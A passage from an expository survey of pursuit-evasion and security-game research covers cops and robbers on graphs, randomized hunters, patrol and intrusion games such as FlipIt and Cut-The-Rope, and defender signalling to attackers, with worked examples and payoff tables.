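These are the researchers' results for networks with n places, where n is large:

| Network | Cops | Drunk robber | Adversarial robber | Cost of drunkenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with rooms | 1 | about 1 | about n | about n |
| Path | 1 | about n/2 | about n | 2 |
| Ring | 2 | about n/4 | about n/2 | 2 |
| Broom, half of it handle | 1 | about n/8 | about n | 8 |
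| Regularly branching tree | 1 | proportional to n | proportional to n log n | proportional to log n |
| Square grid | 2 | proportional to n | unknown | unknown |

On a path, a cop who can't see the robber starts at one end and walks to the other. A drunk robber wanders back and forth without getting far, so on average she meets him about halfway. An adversarial robber goes to the far end, so catching him takes about twice as long. Kehagias and Prałat (2011), in *Some remarks on cops and drunk robbers*, found the same ratio of 2 for a cop who can see the robber. She starts in the middle, which halves both capture times.

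Seeing the cop helps the robber more on a path than in the rooms around the hub. Suppose the cop tosses a coin to decide which end to start from. A robber who cannot see her has to choose one route without knowing the result. If one cop started from each end, they would meet in the middle after about n/2 turns, and one of them would have caught him by then. The other, working alone, would need at most n turns. The cop's average capture time is therefore at most about 3n/4, compared with n against a robber who sees where she starts, so being observed adds at least about n/4 turns.

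A broom is a path, called the handle, with a cluster of single places, the bristles, attached to one end. If the handle contains a share c of all the places, the cost of drunkenness is about 2/c², or 200 when the handle contains one tenth of them. The cop starts where the bristles meet the handle. A drunk robber who begins in the bristles walks into her on his first move, so he lasts long only if he begins on the handle. An adversarial robber hides in the bristles, and she has to check them one by one.

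In a tree, the adversarial robber tries to stay two steps from the cop and, when he can, nearer the root than she is. She can catch him only at a leaf, and after each failure she has to return to the root and try another branch. For a binary tree with ten levels below the root, which has 2,047 vertices, the bounds proved by Kehagias and colleagues put the capture time between about 5,100 and 11,300 turns. A cop who just waits at the root of the same tree catches a drunk robber in about 4,100 turns on average, even if he starts at a leaf.

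The paper gives only an upper limit on the search time for the grid. The two cops guess the robber's position and each of his moves, and chase this imaginary robber. If every guess is right, they catch the real one, and if not, they start again. On a grid of ten by ten places, this limit is 5.7 billion turns, which gives almost no indication of how long a good search would take.

### Evaders who cannot see the hunter

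*Randomized Pursuit-Evasion in Graphs* (Adler, Räcke and colleagues, 2002) studies a game in which a hunter and a rabbit move on a graph without seeing each other. In each round, the hunter stays put or moves to a neighbouring vertex. The paper considers a rabbit restricted to the same moves and one who can jump to any vertex. The rabbit may know the hunter's strategy but not her position, so he is a blind attacker.

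They give the hunter a strategy that works on any connected network and against both rabbits. Its expected capture time is at most proportional to n times the logarithm of the network's diameter, the largest distance between two places. No hunter can get the expected capture time below n against the jumping rabbit, because the rabbit can pick a new place at random in every round, which gives her a 1/n chance of catching him each time.

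That rabbit chooses its place independently each round. Komarov and Winkler (2013), in *Cops vs. Gambler*, call such an evader a gambler: he fixes a probability for each place in advance and draws a new place from that distribution every round. If the cop knows the distribution, the capture time with best play on both sides is exactly n on every connected network with n places. On a tree, she always enters the branch whose places have the highest average probability, and she stops for good at the first place whose own probability is at least the average for its branch. On any other network, she ignores enough links that the remaining ones form a tree.

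If she doesn't know the distribution, she can still keep the capture time below 2n by touring the whole network and staying an extra turn at each dead end, so that she visits every place at least twice per tour.

| Evader on a ring of n places | Capture time |
|---|---|
| Hides in one place | about n/2 |
| Gambler whose distribution the cop doesn't know | about 1.08n |
| Jumping rabbit | proportional to n log n |

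The rabbit gains the extra factor by making his position in one round depend on his position in the last. Babichenko, Peres and colleagues (2012), in *Hunter, Cauchy Rabbit, and Optimal Kakeya Sets*, give a proof of this for the ring. It works by imagining that the game continues after a capture and counting how often the two players meet:

1. The rabbit chooses his starting place at random and moves so that he is equally likely to be anywhere in every round. Whatever the hunter does, she then expects two meetings in 2n rounds.
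2. The chance of at least one meeting in the first n rounds is at most 2 divided by the expected number of meetings once one has happened. The rabbit therefore wants his meetings to come in clusters.
3. He mostly makes short jumps, with an occasional long one. After i rounds, his chance of being at any particular place within i steps of where he was is at least a constant divided by i.
4. A hunter who has just met him is also within i steps after i rounds. The expected number of further meetings is therefore at least a constant times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like log n.
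5. Her chance of catching him in n rounds is at most a constant divided by log n, so the capture time is at least proportional to n log n.

The hunter can match this by choosing a random starting place and a random constant speed between zero and one place per round. The rabbit can exploit a predictable speed. If she mostly walks at full speed and only occasionally pauses or turns round, he can walk √n steps to the right, jump 2√n to the left, and repeat. The time she takes to catch him is then proportional to n^1.5. On a ring of 10,000 places, that is about 11 times n log n, if the constants are the same.

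The hunter's best strategy against a hider or an unknown gambler on a ring is to toss a coin for the direction and keep circling. A rabbit who knows her strategy can circle at full speed too. Half the time they go the same way and she never catches him, so her average capture time is infinite. Her loss from preparing for an evader who doesn't plan his moves is therefore unlimited here, even though the rabbit can't see her.

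The more recent Hunters and Rabbit game has almost the same name but different rules. Its hunters can shoot at any place without travelling there, and an invisible rabbit has to move to a neighbouring place after every miss. The hunters need a sequence of shots that is certain to hit the rabbit, not one that only does well on average. *Blindfolded pursuit with delays of your choice* (2026) reports that on a grid the number of hunters needed is about half the length of the shorter side. *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* (2026) shows that the game is at least as hard to solve as any NP-complete problem.

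### A rabbit who sees only next door

In another version, the rabbit sees a hunter only when she is at a neighbouring place. Two hunters can then catch him with high probability on any network.

A reactive rabbit moves only when he sees a hunter. A general rabbit can move at any time, so a place that the hunters have searched may not stay empty. If one hunter can catch the general rabbit on a graph, she can also catch the reactive rabbit there, because the general rabbit could choose to behave like the reactive one. For both kinds, fast algorithms can decide whether one hunter is enough on a given graph.

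The number of pursuers needed depends on how far the evader can see. On any connected network, one pursuer is enough to catch a blind evader, and two are enough if he can see adjacent places. But if he can see the pursuers everywhere, no fixed number of them is enough on every network. On a ring of four places, for example, he can always stay opposite a single pursuer. Kehagias and colleagues show that the same number of pursuers is enough even when they can't see the evader, as long as they randomise their moves and accept a longer average search.

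### An intruder on his way through a building

*On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* (Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2019) models an intruder who has to walk through a building to reach a target while a guard patrols it. At every time step, the guard earns a reward for seeing him, which falls with the square of the distance between them and is zero if something blocks her view. She wants the total to be high and he wants it to be low. Unlike the patrol boat's attacker, he is exposed on the way to his target.

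The paper compares an intruder who learns the guard's whole route in advance, one who knows only the probabilities of her routes, and one who knows the probabilities and also sees where she is at every step. The method starts with one copy of the floor plan for each time step. Arrows lead from each place to the places a player can reach by the next step, so a route through the building becomes a path along the arrows.

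When the intruder knows only the probabilities, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The guard's randomised strategy gives each arrow a probability, just as in the Los Angeles patrols.
2. The expected cost to the intruder of using an arrow is the sum, over all the places where she might be, of the probability that she is there times what she would earn. This is linear in her probabilities.
3. His best reply is the path with the lowest total cost, so he faces a shortest-path problem.
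4. The length of the shortest path is the largest total that is possible if no arrow adds more than its cost. This condition is also linear, so one linear program can choose the guard's probabilities and calculate his best reply together.

An intruder who learns the route in advance also faces a shortest-path problem. But the guard now has to pick one route, so every probability must be 0 or 1. This turns her linear program into a mixed integer program, which can be much slower to solve.

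When the intruder sees the guard at every step, he can change his route, so an arrow no longer has a fixed cost. For a given patrol, he solves a Markov decision process whose state is the time and both players' positions. His expected future cost is the average of the costs that follow each of her possible moves, weighted by the moves' probabilities. When the guard is choosing her patrol, both the probabilities and the future costs are unknown. Her program multiplies them together, so it is bilinear, as it was for the patrol boat.

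The guard's best payoff is highest when the intruder knows only the probabilities of her routes, lowest when he learns her route in advance, and in between when he watches her step by step. Watching her can't hurt him, because extra information never hurts a player in a zero-sum game. She can't do worse than if he had learned her route in advance, because she could always commit to a single route.

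For example, suppose a guard spends two time steps in one of two corridors, with no time to switch. An intruder walks through in two steps and can switch corridors halfway. The guard earns 1 for each step they spend in the same corridor.

| What the intruder knows | Guard's best expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Her route in advance | 0 |
| Only the probabilities | 1 |
| The probabilities, and her position after each step | 0.5 |

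The watching intruder has to guess for the first step but always avoids her in the second.

Kira and colleagues calculated the intruder's best replies to a robot that patrols a square grid at random, in problems with up to 20 billion states. The guard's payoff was generally much smaller when the intruder could watch the robot. Watching made no difference to the payoff when the intruder had only just enough time to reach his target, because he had no time for a detour. Adding a few obstacles let the watching intruder stay out of sight, and the guard's payoff fell to zero. With many obstacles, the payoff rose again because the intruder had fewer routes to choose from.

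These comparisons hold the patrol fixed, so they show how much a random patrol loses when someone watches it, but not how much the best patrol would lose. The researchers computed the guard's best strategy only for an intruder who knows just the probabilities. The random patrol did worse relative to that strategy in buildings with more obstacles.

### When only the evader can see

In Kira and colleagues' model, the intruder watches a guard who chooses each move based only on the time and her current position. She might do better if she also remembered where she had been, because that affects where the intruder is likely to be. The cops in the invisible-robber game use this kind of memory, since the robber is less likely to be in a place they have just searched.

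Both situations are one-sided partially observable games, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part of the state. A network administrator plays the same kind of game when she doesn't know which of her computers an intruder controls.

The hub with two rooms shows how to solve one. Suppose the cop is in the hub and the robber is in the left room with probability p. If she tries the left room first, she needs 1 turn if he is there and 3 if he isn't, or 3 − 2p on average. If she tries the right room first, she needs 1 + 2p on average. Her best result is the smaller of these, which rises from 1 turn at p = 0 to 2 at p = 1/2, then falls back to 1 at p = 1. The robber chooses where to hide, so he sets p to 1/2 and lasts 2 turns on average. The cop tosses a coin to decide where to look first, so she also needs 2 turns on average, whichever room he is in.

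In larger games, the value at each belief is again the lowest of many straight lines, because any fixed plan has an expected capture time that is linear in the probabilities. A program can find it by repeating these steps:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the capture time for every belief.
2. At a given belief, set up a small game for the next turn. The pursuer chooses probabilities for her moves, and the evader chooses probabilities for his from each place where he might be.
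3. For each pair of choices, work out the pursuer's new belief if she doesn't catch him. The capture time is one turn plus the estimate for that new belief.
4. Solve the small game and use its value as the new estimate.

This works because the evader sees everything the pursuer sees and can work out her belief. If each side had private information, the pursuer would have to consider what the evader believes about her, what he thinks she believes, and so on. There are still infinitely many beliefs, so practical methods compute upper and lower bounds on the value and refine them at the beliefs likely to arise in play.

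### Pursuers that learn

A pursuer can also learn a strategy by trial and error instead of calculating one, but the result depends on the evaders she practises against. With four rooms around a hub, a cop who trains against a drunk robber may learn either the random search or waiting in the hub, because both take 0.8 turns on average. If she learns to wait, she will never catch a robber who hides.

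Training a cop against a robber who always hides in the same room has a similar problem. A cop who starts in the hub learns to go to his room first and catches him in one turn. If he then learns her route, he moves to the room she visits last and lasts seven turns. If she retrains, he can move again, and this can continue indefinitely. Searching the rooms in random order would take four turns on average wherever he hid. A program can avoid the loop by keeping all the old hiding places and routes and finding the best mixture of them, as Korzhyk's algorithm for airport security does with sets of probabilities. The learning intruder that Ward and colleagues built to test patrols could serve as the adaptive robber.

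In Wang and Masoud (2021), *Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game*, both sides learn while they play. A hacker compromises one sensor in a network of connected vehicles at each time step, and the defender scans several. Neither knows the other's strategy, and each sees only the results of its own choices. The hacker's algorithm gives each sensor a weight and picks sensors with high weights more often, but sometimes tries others at random. When an attack succeeds, the algorithm raises that sensor's weight, and raises it more if the sensor was unlikely to be chosen. The defender uses a version of the same method that can choose several sensors at once, and the number of sensors can change over time.

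Wang and Masoud prove that the defender's regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps. Regret is how much more the best fixed choice of sensors would have earned than she did against the same attacks. Her average regret per time step therefore shrinks towards zero.

This comparison treats the hacker's past choices as fixed, although he would have chosen differently if she had. It still gives her a useful guarantee. If she scans three of ten sensors each round, some set of three must have received at least 30% of his attacks, whatever he did, so in the long run she catches him at least about 30% of the time. Scanning three sensors at random would also achieve 30%, and she can't guarantee more because he can choose his sensor at random.

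The argument assumes that the defender can scan any sensors at any time. A hunter on a graph can reach only neighbouring places, so each choice limits her next ones. The best fixed choice in hindsight would be a single place to stand, and a robber who can see her there has no reason to go near it.

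## Computer intrusions: the attacker who learns when the system was last reset

The hacker in Wang and Masoud's game starts a new attack in every round, whereas an intruder who has taken over a computer usually wants to keep control of it without the owner noticing. The owner cannot tell whether an intruder is inside, so she resets the machine from time to time, for example by reinstalling its software or changing its passwords, and each reset removes anyone who is. The state here is the time since the last reset.

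Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) introduced FlipIt, a game widely used to model this contest. Two players want to control one resource. Either can take it over at any moment by making a move, and every move has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving. A player's benefit is the share of the time he is in control, minus the average cost of his moves per unit of time.

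The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's costs do not benefit the defender. The defender does best by making break-ins so unprofitable that the attacker gives up. In the example that follows, a reset costs the defender the equivalent of one hour of control, and a break-in costs the attacker the equivalent of four.

### Regular resets

Suppose the defender resets every D hours, starting at a random time, and each break-in lowers the attacker's payoff by the value of k hours of control. A blind attacker may know D but not when the last reset took place. His break-in is equally likely to fall anywhere between two resets, so he keeps control for D/2 hours on average. He gains only if D/2 is more than k, so the defender drives him out by resetting more often than once every 2k hours. In the example she must reset slightly more often than every 8 hours, which leaves her with a benefit of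 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

The defender does better if the attacker knows how often she resets the machine. If neither side knows how often the other moves, then in the Nash equilibrium she resets it every 8 hours and he breaks in every 32. He controls the machine an eighth of the time, which only just covers his costs, and her payoff is 0.75 instead of the 0.875 she gets when he knows how often she resets.

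Van Dijk and colleagues then let the attacker learn the time of the last reset whenever he breaks in. If the defender resets at regular intervals, he can work out the whole timetable from one break-in. He then breaks in just after each reset and keeps control for the full D hours until the next one, instead of D/2. If she resets every 8 hours, he is in control practically all the time and earns 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, while her resets achieve nothing and leave her with −0.125. To drive him out, she has to reset more often than once every k hours, here 4, which leaves her with 0.75.

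### Resets at random times

The defender can instead draw the time to each new reset from an exponential distribution, which gives the same completely random timing as a Poisson process. The chance of a reset in the next minute is then always the same, however long ago the last one was. This makes the attacker's knowledge worthless:

1. He breaks in and learns that the last reset was x hours ago.
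2. The time until the next reset has the same distribution whatever x is.
3. The best time to wait before breaking in again is therefore also the same whatever x is.
4. So he breaks in at regular intervals and does no better than an attacker who knows only the average rate of resets.

If resets come at an average rate of λ per hour and the attacker breaks in every d hours, he controls the system for an average of (1 − e^(−λd))/λ hours out of every d. This is less than 1/λ, the average time until the next reset. If 1/λ is k or less, each break-in gains him less than k hours of control, so he does better not to attack. The defender therefore drives out both blind and watching attackers with resets every 4 hours on average.

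Against a blind attacker, a regular schedule needs only half as many resets as a random one to hold him to the same average time in control per break-in. This is because random gaps vary in length, and a break-in is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. He keeps control for 4 hours on average if every gap is 8 hours long, but for 8 hours if the gaps are random and average 8 hours. Against these random resets, he breaks in about every 13.4 hours and is in control 48% of the time. He earns 0.19 and the defender earns 0.39.

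Van Dijk and colleagues found a compromise in simulations, in which the defender pauses for a fixed time after each reset and only then starts the random wait. The pause avoids wasting a reset soon after the last one. For costs in the same ratio as in the example, the best schedule they found has a pause of 4.8 hours and a random wait averaging 2.2 hours. It drives the attacker out and leaves the defender with 0.86.

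That schedule works only because the attacker has to spend effort on a break-in to learn anything. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that someone who has stolen a password can discover a reset just by trying to log in. If he can check constantly without effort, he notices every reset and can break in again immediately. Each break-in then gives him control for the whole gap between resets, so resets keep him out only if the gaps average 4 hours or less. The last column of the table follows from their model, although they did not analyse this attacker.

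| Defender's resets | Blind attacker | Learns the last reset when he breaks in | Notices every reset at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 8 hours | 0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| At random, every 8 hours on average | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.125 |
| Pause of 4.8 hours, then a random wait | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| At random, every 4 hours on average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the attacker has to break in to learn about resets, the loss from being observed and the loss from needless caution are each about 0.02 under the best known schedule. The loss from ignoring observation is 0.98. If the attacker notices resets at once, the first two losses are 0.125 each and the third is 0.875.

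With exponential timing, the defender should drive the attacker out only if a reset costs her less than 0.854 times what a break-in costs him. If the two costs are equal, driving him out would use up everything she gains. Her best exponential schedule then tolerates him, and she earns 0.13 while he earns 0.54. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend systems with low reset costs, such as virtual machines, which an administrator can quickly rebuild from a clean copy. They leave open which schedule is best against an attacker who learns the last reset, and they conjecture that a defender who also gets information during the game could do better.

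### Choosing when to respond

FlipIt's defender resets without knowing whether anyone has broken in. In practice, monitoring software produces alerts, and a defender can wait to reset until they look serious. Research on automated intrusion response trains programs to decide when to act, usually against static attackers. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) cites about two dozen papers of this kind, including the pair's own earlier work, in which the attacker followed a fixed script. The 2023 paper instead uses a "dynamic" attacker, who adapts his strategy to the defender's.

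In their game, each player repeatedly decides whether to continue or to "stop", which means taking one of a limited number of actions. The attacker has two stops, the first to start an intrusion and the second to end it. The defender has seven, each a defensive measure, and the last one cuts the network off from the outside. She loses a fixed amount for every time step with an intruder inside. Taking a measure earns her a reward during an intrusion but harms her when there is no intruder. The game is zero-sum.

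The defender sees only the number of alerts, weighted by severity. Harmless users cause alerts too, so she uses Bayes' rule to update her belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way. For example, if she believes there is a 10% chance of an intrusion and then sees a number of alerts that is six times as likely during an intrusion as without one, her belief rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

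Hammar and Stadler prove that simple rules are enough for a best response:

- The defender has a best response that takes the next measure once her belief reaches a threshold. The threshold rises as she runs out of measures. This holds if larger numbers of alerts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was almost exactly true in their data.
- The attacker has a best response that starts an intrusion only when the defender is unlikely to act, and breaks it off when she becomes likely to. This holds if she is more likely to act the higher her belief is, and certain to act when she is sure.

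With seven measures, the defender's rule consists of seven numbers and the attacker's of fourteen. A computer can therefore learn good rules by self-play, in which two programs train against each other. In each round, each program learns a best response to the other's current strategy, adds it to its past responses, and plays a random mixture of them all. Keeping the old responses prevents the endless loop that trapped the learning cop and robber. After about 100 rounds, neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.

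They estimated how often alerts occurred from 23,000 time steps on a copy of a company network with 31 devices. They then compared the defender trained by self-play with two fixed rules, one that acted on any alert and one based on Snort, a common intrusion-detection program. As the attacker learned, the trained defender's reward rose, while the reward under both fixed rules fell. Intrusions lasted two time steps on average against the trained defender and three against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the rule that acted on any alert, but only because it tended to use up all its measures before an intrusion began.

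The experiment shows that fixed rules get worse when the attacker learns and the defender does not. It does not show how a defender trained on a fixed script would do against an attacker who departs from it, because neither fixed rule came from training against a static attacker. The attacker is also limited to deciding when to start and stop, and his actions inside the network are a random sequence from a fixed list.

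### Adapting to the strategy and to the state

Hammar and Stadler call an attacker "dynamic" if he adapts to the defender's strategy, but a committed attacker does that too. Their attacker also adapts to the state. He sees every alert and every measure the defender has taken, so he can work out her belief at each step and start his attack when she is unsuspecting. The comparison with fixed rules does not separate the advantage of adapting to her strategy from the advantage of adapting to the state.

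In FlipIt, when resets come every 8 hours, an attacker who knows the schedule but not the time of the last reset cannot earn anything, while one who also learns that time earns 0.5.

Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game*, also compare levels of knowledge. They describe attackers with a fixed strategy as a common simplification but rare in practice. In their game, the attacker takes over one more machine at every step, and the defender shuts the network down when the number of alerts reaches a threshold. The attacker keeps his gains only if he leaves before the shutdown.

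Suppose the threshold is one alert and the chance of an alert is 19% per step, which is what their formula gives when attacks and harmless activity each cause an alert 10% of the time. An attacker who sees the alert count leaves as soon as an alert appears, with 5.3 machines on average. An attacker who knows the threshold and the probabilities but can't see the count has to decide in advance when to leave. His best plan is to leave after five steps, with 2.2 machines on average. Seeing the alert count therefore gains an attacker about 3.1 machines on average.

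In Galinkin and colleagues' simulations of 400 combinations of alert probabilities, fully informed attackers did much better than the others. An attacker who knew neither the probabilities nor the count did very badly unless he could practise against the same defender first.

### Should the attacker see everything?

In these models the defender usually sees little and the attacker sees everything, as when a cop searches for an invisible robber who can see her. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for assuming that the attacker sees everything: it is true of insiders, defenders generally do not know what an attacker can see, and it makes the game easier to solve.

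The first two reasons amount to caution, and Khakpour and Parker (2022) explain in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* why that caution is safe. A defender who wins against an attacker who sees everything also wins against one who sees less. The same holds in any zero-sum game, including Hammar and Stadler's, but it can fail in other games, as in the airport example, where one guard could cover targets only in pairs.

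Even where caution is safe, it may lower the defender's payoff, as it did for the robots on the fence. In FlipIt, a defender who needlessly prepares for an attacker who notices every reset loses 0.125. Hammar and Stadler tested only an attacker who sees everything, so the loss in their game is unknown. An outsider who has just broken into one machine is unlikely to see the defender's whole alert log. The defender's uncertainty about what the attacker sees is also a reason to solve the game for several possibilities and compare the results, as Galinkin and colleagues did.

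The reduction in computation is real, as it was for the cop and the invisible robber, but it is not evidence of what attackers can see. Treating riders as fixed in the Los Angeles model also reduced computation, but it made the defender's prospects look too good. Assuming an attacker who sees everything makes them look too bad, which is the safer error when the defender needs a guarantee.

The attacker in the 2025 paper sees everything, including the state, which is the number of servers he has compromised. The defender can restore all the servers at once, like a reset in FlipIt. But each player starts with a possibly wrong idea of the game and of how far ahead the other plans. Both update these ideas with Bayes' rule as they play and keep improving their strategies. The attacker therefore responds to the state immediately but adapts to the defender's strategy gradually.

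### Cut-The-Rope

In the game Cut-The-Rope, an intruder moves step by step through a network towards a valuable target. The defender does not know where he is. She returns at random times, and if she checks a place he has passed through, he loses his progress beyond it. In the original game, he chooses a whole path without knowing anything about her choices. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) lets him gather information first.

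The defender's visits are memoryless, as in FlipIt's exponential schedule. If she visits once per unit of time on average and the attacker takes an average of two steps in that time, he completes his next step before she returns with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. He therefore has a 44% chance of reaching a target two steps away before she returns, and a 13% chance of reaching one five steps away.

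Before he moves, the defender chooses a fixed number of places to protect, and he fails if he enters one. Kouam and Rass compare three attackers:

- An informed attacker knows exactly which places she has protected.
- A partly informed attacker has a belief about how likely each place is to be protected. The defender knows only the distribution from which that belief comes.
- A blind attacker assumes that every choice of places is equally likely.

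All three can choose a new direction at every place they reach, but they learn nothing new about the defender on the way. Each would therefore do just as well to plan his whole path at the start, and any difference between them comes from what they knew beforehand.

In the paper's small example, the attacker can reach the target by a short route through B, a short route through C, or a longer one through D and E. He succeeds with probability 0.80 on an unprotected short route and 0.35 on the long one. The defender can protect one of the four places. An informed attacker avoids the protected place, so he always has an 80% chance. An attacker who thinks all four are equally likely to be protected might go through B. If the defender chooses at random, this attacker succeeds with probability 3/4 × 0.80 = 0.60.

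Kouam and Rass compare the 0.80 with the 0.60, but the gap depends on how the defender uses the attacker's ignorance. If she can predict that he will go through B, she protects B and he never succeeds. If she protects B and he goes through C, he succeeds 80% of the time. She can avoid this gamble by tossing a coin to decide whether to protect B or C. Even an attacker who knows about the coin, but not how it landed, then succeeds with probability 0.40 at most. The loss from being observed in this example is therefore 0.40.

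They also tested the model on networks based on real systems, including MiR100, a mobile robot for moving goods, and Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application. They compared their placements with a rule that protects places on the attacker's shortest path.

| Network | Places | Links | Best placement depends on what the attacker knows? | Attacker's success, five places protected: best placement | Same, shortest-path rule |
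|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 | 16 | 24 | No | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 33 | 57 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.275 |

On MiR100, the best placement and the attacker's chances were the same at all three levels of information. That network has few routes, and many of them pass through one place, so he usually has the same best move whatever he believes. On Unguard, he has several good routes, so his choice depends on what he thinks the defender has protected. Against a partly informed attacker, the placement designed for that attacker therefore did better than the one designed for an informed attacker. The last two columns measure the benefit of a good placement over a crude rule, not the benefit of keeping the placement secret.

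The model assumes that the defender always catches an intruder at a protected place and learns nothing from earlier visits. It also excludes randomised placements, because Kouam and Rass think administrators need clear instructions. An attacker who knows the defender's strategy therefore knows exactly which places she has protected. The model doesn't cover attackers who know only her probabilities. Against them, the coin toss in the small example would halve the risk.

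## Signals the defender sends on purpose

A defender who can choose what the attacker learns may gain by revealing some information. Most defenders so far have tried to reveal nothing, because an intruder who knows which computers are protected avoids them, but the leaks they feared were outside their control.

In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) study a two-stage game. First the defender deploys her guards at random, with probabilities the attacker knows, and he chooses a target. Then she sends him a signal about that target, and he either attacks or withdraws. If he withdraws, both get a payoff of 0. The probability of each signal depends on whether the target is guarded, and she commits to these probabilities in advance. He knows them too.

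### The captain's announcement

In their example, n − 1 air marshals protect 2n equally important flights, and the attacker boards one of them. With n = 10, nine marshals protect 20 flights, and each flight has a marshal with probability 45%. If the attacker strikes an unguarded flight, he gets 1 and the defender gets −2. If he strikes a guarded one, he gets −1 and she gets 1.

Without signals, the attacker expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 from an attack, so he attacks. The defender then expects 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 1 = −0.65.

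Now suppose the captain can announce that a marshal is on board. The captain does this on every guarded flight and on 9 in 11 unguarded ones.

1. The announcement is true on 45% of flights and false on 0.55 × 9/11 = 45%, so the attacker hears it on 90% of flights.
2. When he hears it, he believes there is a 50% chance of a marshal. An attack would earn him 0 on average, the same as withdrawing. Xu and colleagues assume that he withdraws, so both get 0.
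3. On the other 10% of flights, the captain says nothing. The attacker knows that there is no marshal, so he attacks. He gets 1 and she gets −2.
4. On average, she gets −0.20 and he gets 0.10.

The attacker does exactly as well as he would without signals. Xu and colleagues prove that this is always true of the best signals for a given coverage. The defender gains because the warning deters an attack that would give the attacker 0 and the defender −0.5 on average.

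If the captain always told the truth, the attacker would withdraw from every guarded flight and strike every unguarded one. The table also includes an attacker who can see for himself whether a marshal is aboard.

| Announcements | Attacker can't hear them | Attacker hears them | Attacker sees the marshal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.65 | −0.65 | −1.10 |
| Always true | −0.65 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
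| Half of them false | −0.65 | −0.20 | −1.10 |

If the defender chooses what the attacker observes, she gains 0.45 from being observed, so the loss from being observed is −0.45. The loss from ignoring observation is 0.45, the amount she gives up by staying silent. The loss from needless caution is 0, because an attacker who can't hear the announcements behaves as if there were none. If the attacker can see the marshal, however, the defender loses 0.45 from being observed.

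### When a warning works

The attacker obeys a warning if the probability that it is false, multiplied by his reward for success, is no more than the probability that it is true, multiplied by his penalty for capture. In the example the reward and penalty are equal, so up to half of the warnings can be false. If the reward were twice the penalty, the limit would be a third. At the limit, the attacker does equally well by attacking or withdrawing, so the defender can send slightly fewer false warnings to make withdrawing the better choice.

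In a zero-sum game, a warning that makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and withdrawing makes the defender indifferent too, so she gains nothing when he withdraws. The proof that a free look can't hurt the attacker also implies this.

In other games, Xu and colleagues show that if the attacker would otherwise attack, signals help the defender exactly when his penalty multiplied by her loss from a successful attack is greater than his reward multiplied by her gain from a capture. In the example, these products are 1 × 2 and 1 × 1. The condition tends to hold when she values the target more than he does, or when capture hurts him more than it benefits her.

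If the attacker would otherwise stay away, signals help when the inequality is reversed, and the defender uses them to lure him in. Suppose she watches a decoy computer 60% of the time. He gains 1 if he breaks in unwatched and loses 1 if she catches him. She gains 2 from a capture and loses 1 from a successful break-in. Without signals, he expects −0.2 from attacking, so he stays away and both get 0. But she can warn him a third of the times she is watching and otherwise stay silent. When he gets no warning, he is equally likely to be watched or unwatched, so he is willing to attack, and she gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 on average.

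Xu and colleagues use the same payoffs to show that extra protection can hurt a defender who sends no signals. At 40% coverage the attacker strikes and her utility is 0.2, but at 60% he stays away and it is 0. If she uses the best signals, more coverage never hurts her, which also makes her best strategy easy to compute with two linear programs for each target. In more than 20,000 random games, signals raised the defender's utility, especially when it would otherwise have been negative.

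### Telling a poacher where the rhinos are

The captain's warning works only because the attacker has already chosen his flight. After an announcement, the probability of a marshal is 50% on his own flight but averages 44.7% on the other 19, so he would switch if he could.

*Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who sends a message before the attacker chooses a target. It shows that she gains nothing from the message if the deployment is her only secret, because each message leaves the attacker facing some mixture of deployments, and she could have committed to the best of those mixtures from the start. To benefit from sending messages, she needs to know something else that the attacker doesn't, such as which targets are valuable today.

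In their example, there are two mountain pastures and two lowland pastures, and two rhinos graze on separate pastures of the same kind. A ranger can locate the rhinos by radio and guards one of the two occupied pastures, chosen at random. A poacher gains 2 if he finds an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if he is caught trying to kill one, loses 0.5 if he picks an empty pasture, and gets 0 if he stays at home. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher kills a rhino.

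Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands 55% of the time. A poacher who goes there expects 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05, so he goes, and the ranger loses 2.75 on average. (She could reduce this to 2.58 by guarding the two mountain pastures unequally, which would draw him there instead.)

The ranger can do much better by making a public statement each day. She says "mountains" whenever the rhinos are there, and also on 9 in 11 of the days when they are in the lowlands. When the poacher hears "mountains", which happens on 90% of days, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so every pasture is worth 0 to him and he stays at home. On the other 10% of days, he knows they are in the lowlands, and he kills a rhino half the time. The ranger's average loss falls to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

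If the rhinos chose the lowlands only slightly more than half the time, her loss would be close to 0 with statements and about 2.5 without them. Rabinovich and colleagues call disclosure "arbitrarily more efficient" than a silent allocation because the ratio between the two losses has no upper limit, although the difference in this example never exceeds 2.5.

They also tested the model on about 2,500 random games with 15 targets. Disclosure helped more when the defender had more possible secrets and when the players' interests were less directly opposed. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) extends the idea to attackers whose payoffs the defender doesn't know. She sends different signals to different types of attacker.

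### Drones that miss poachers

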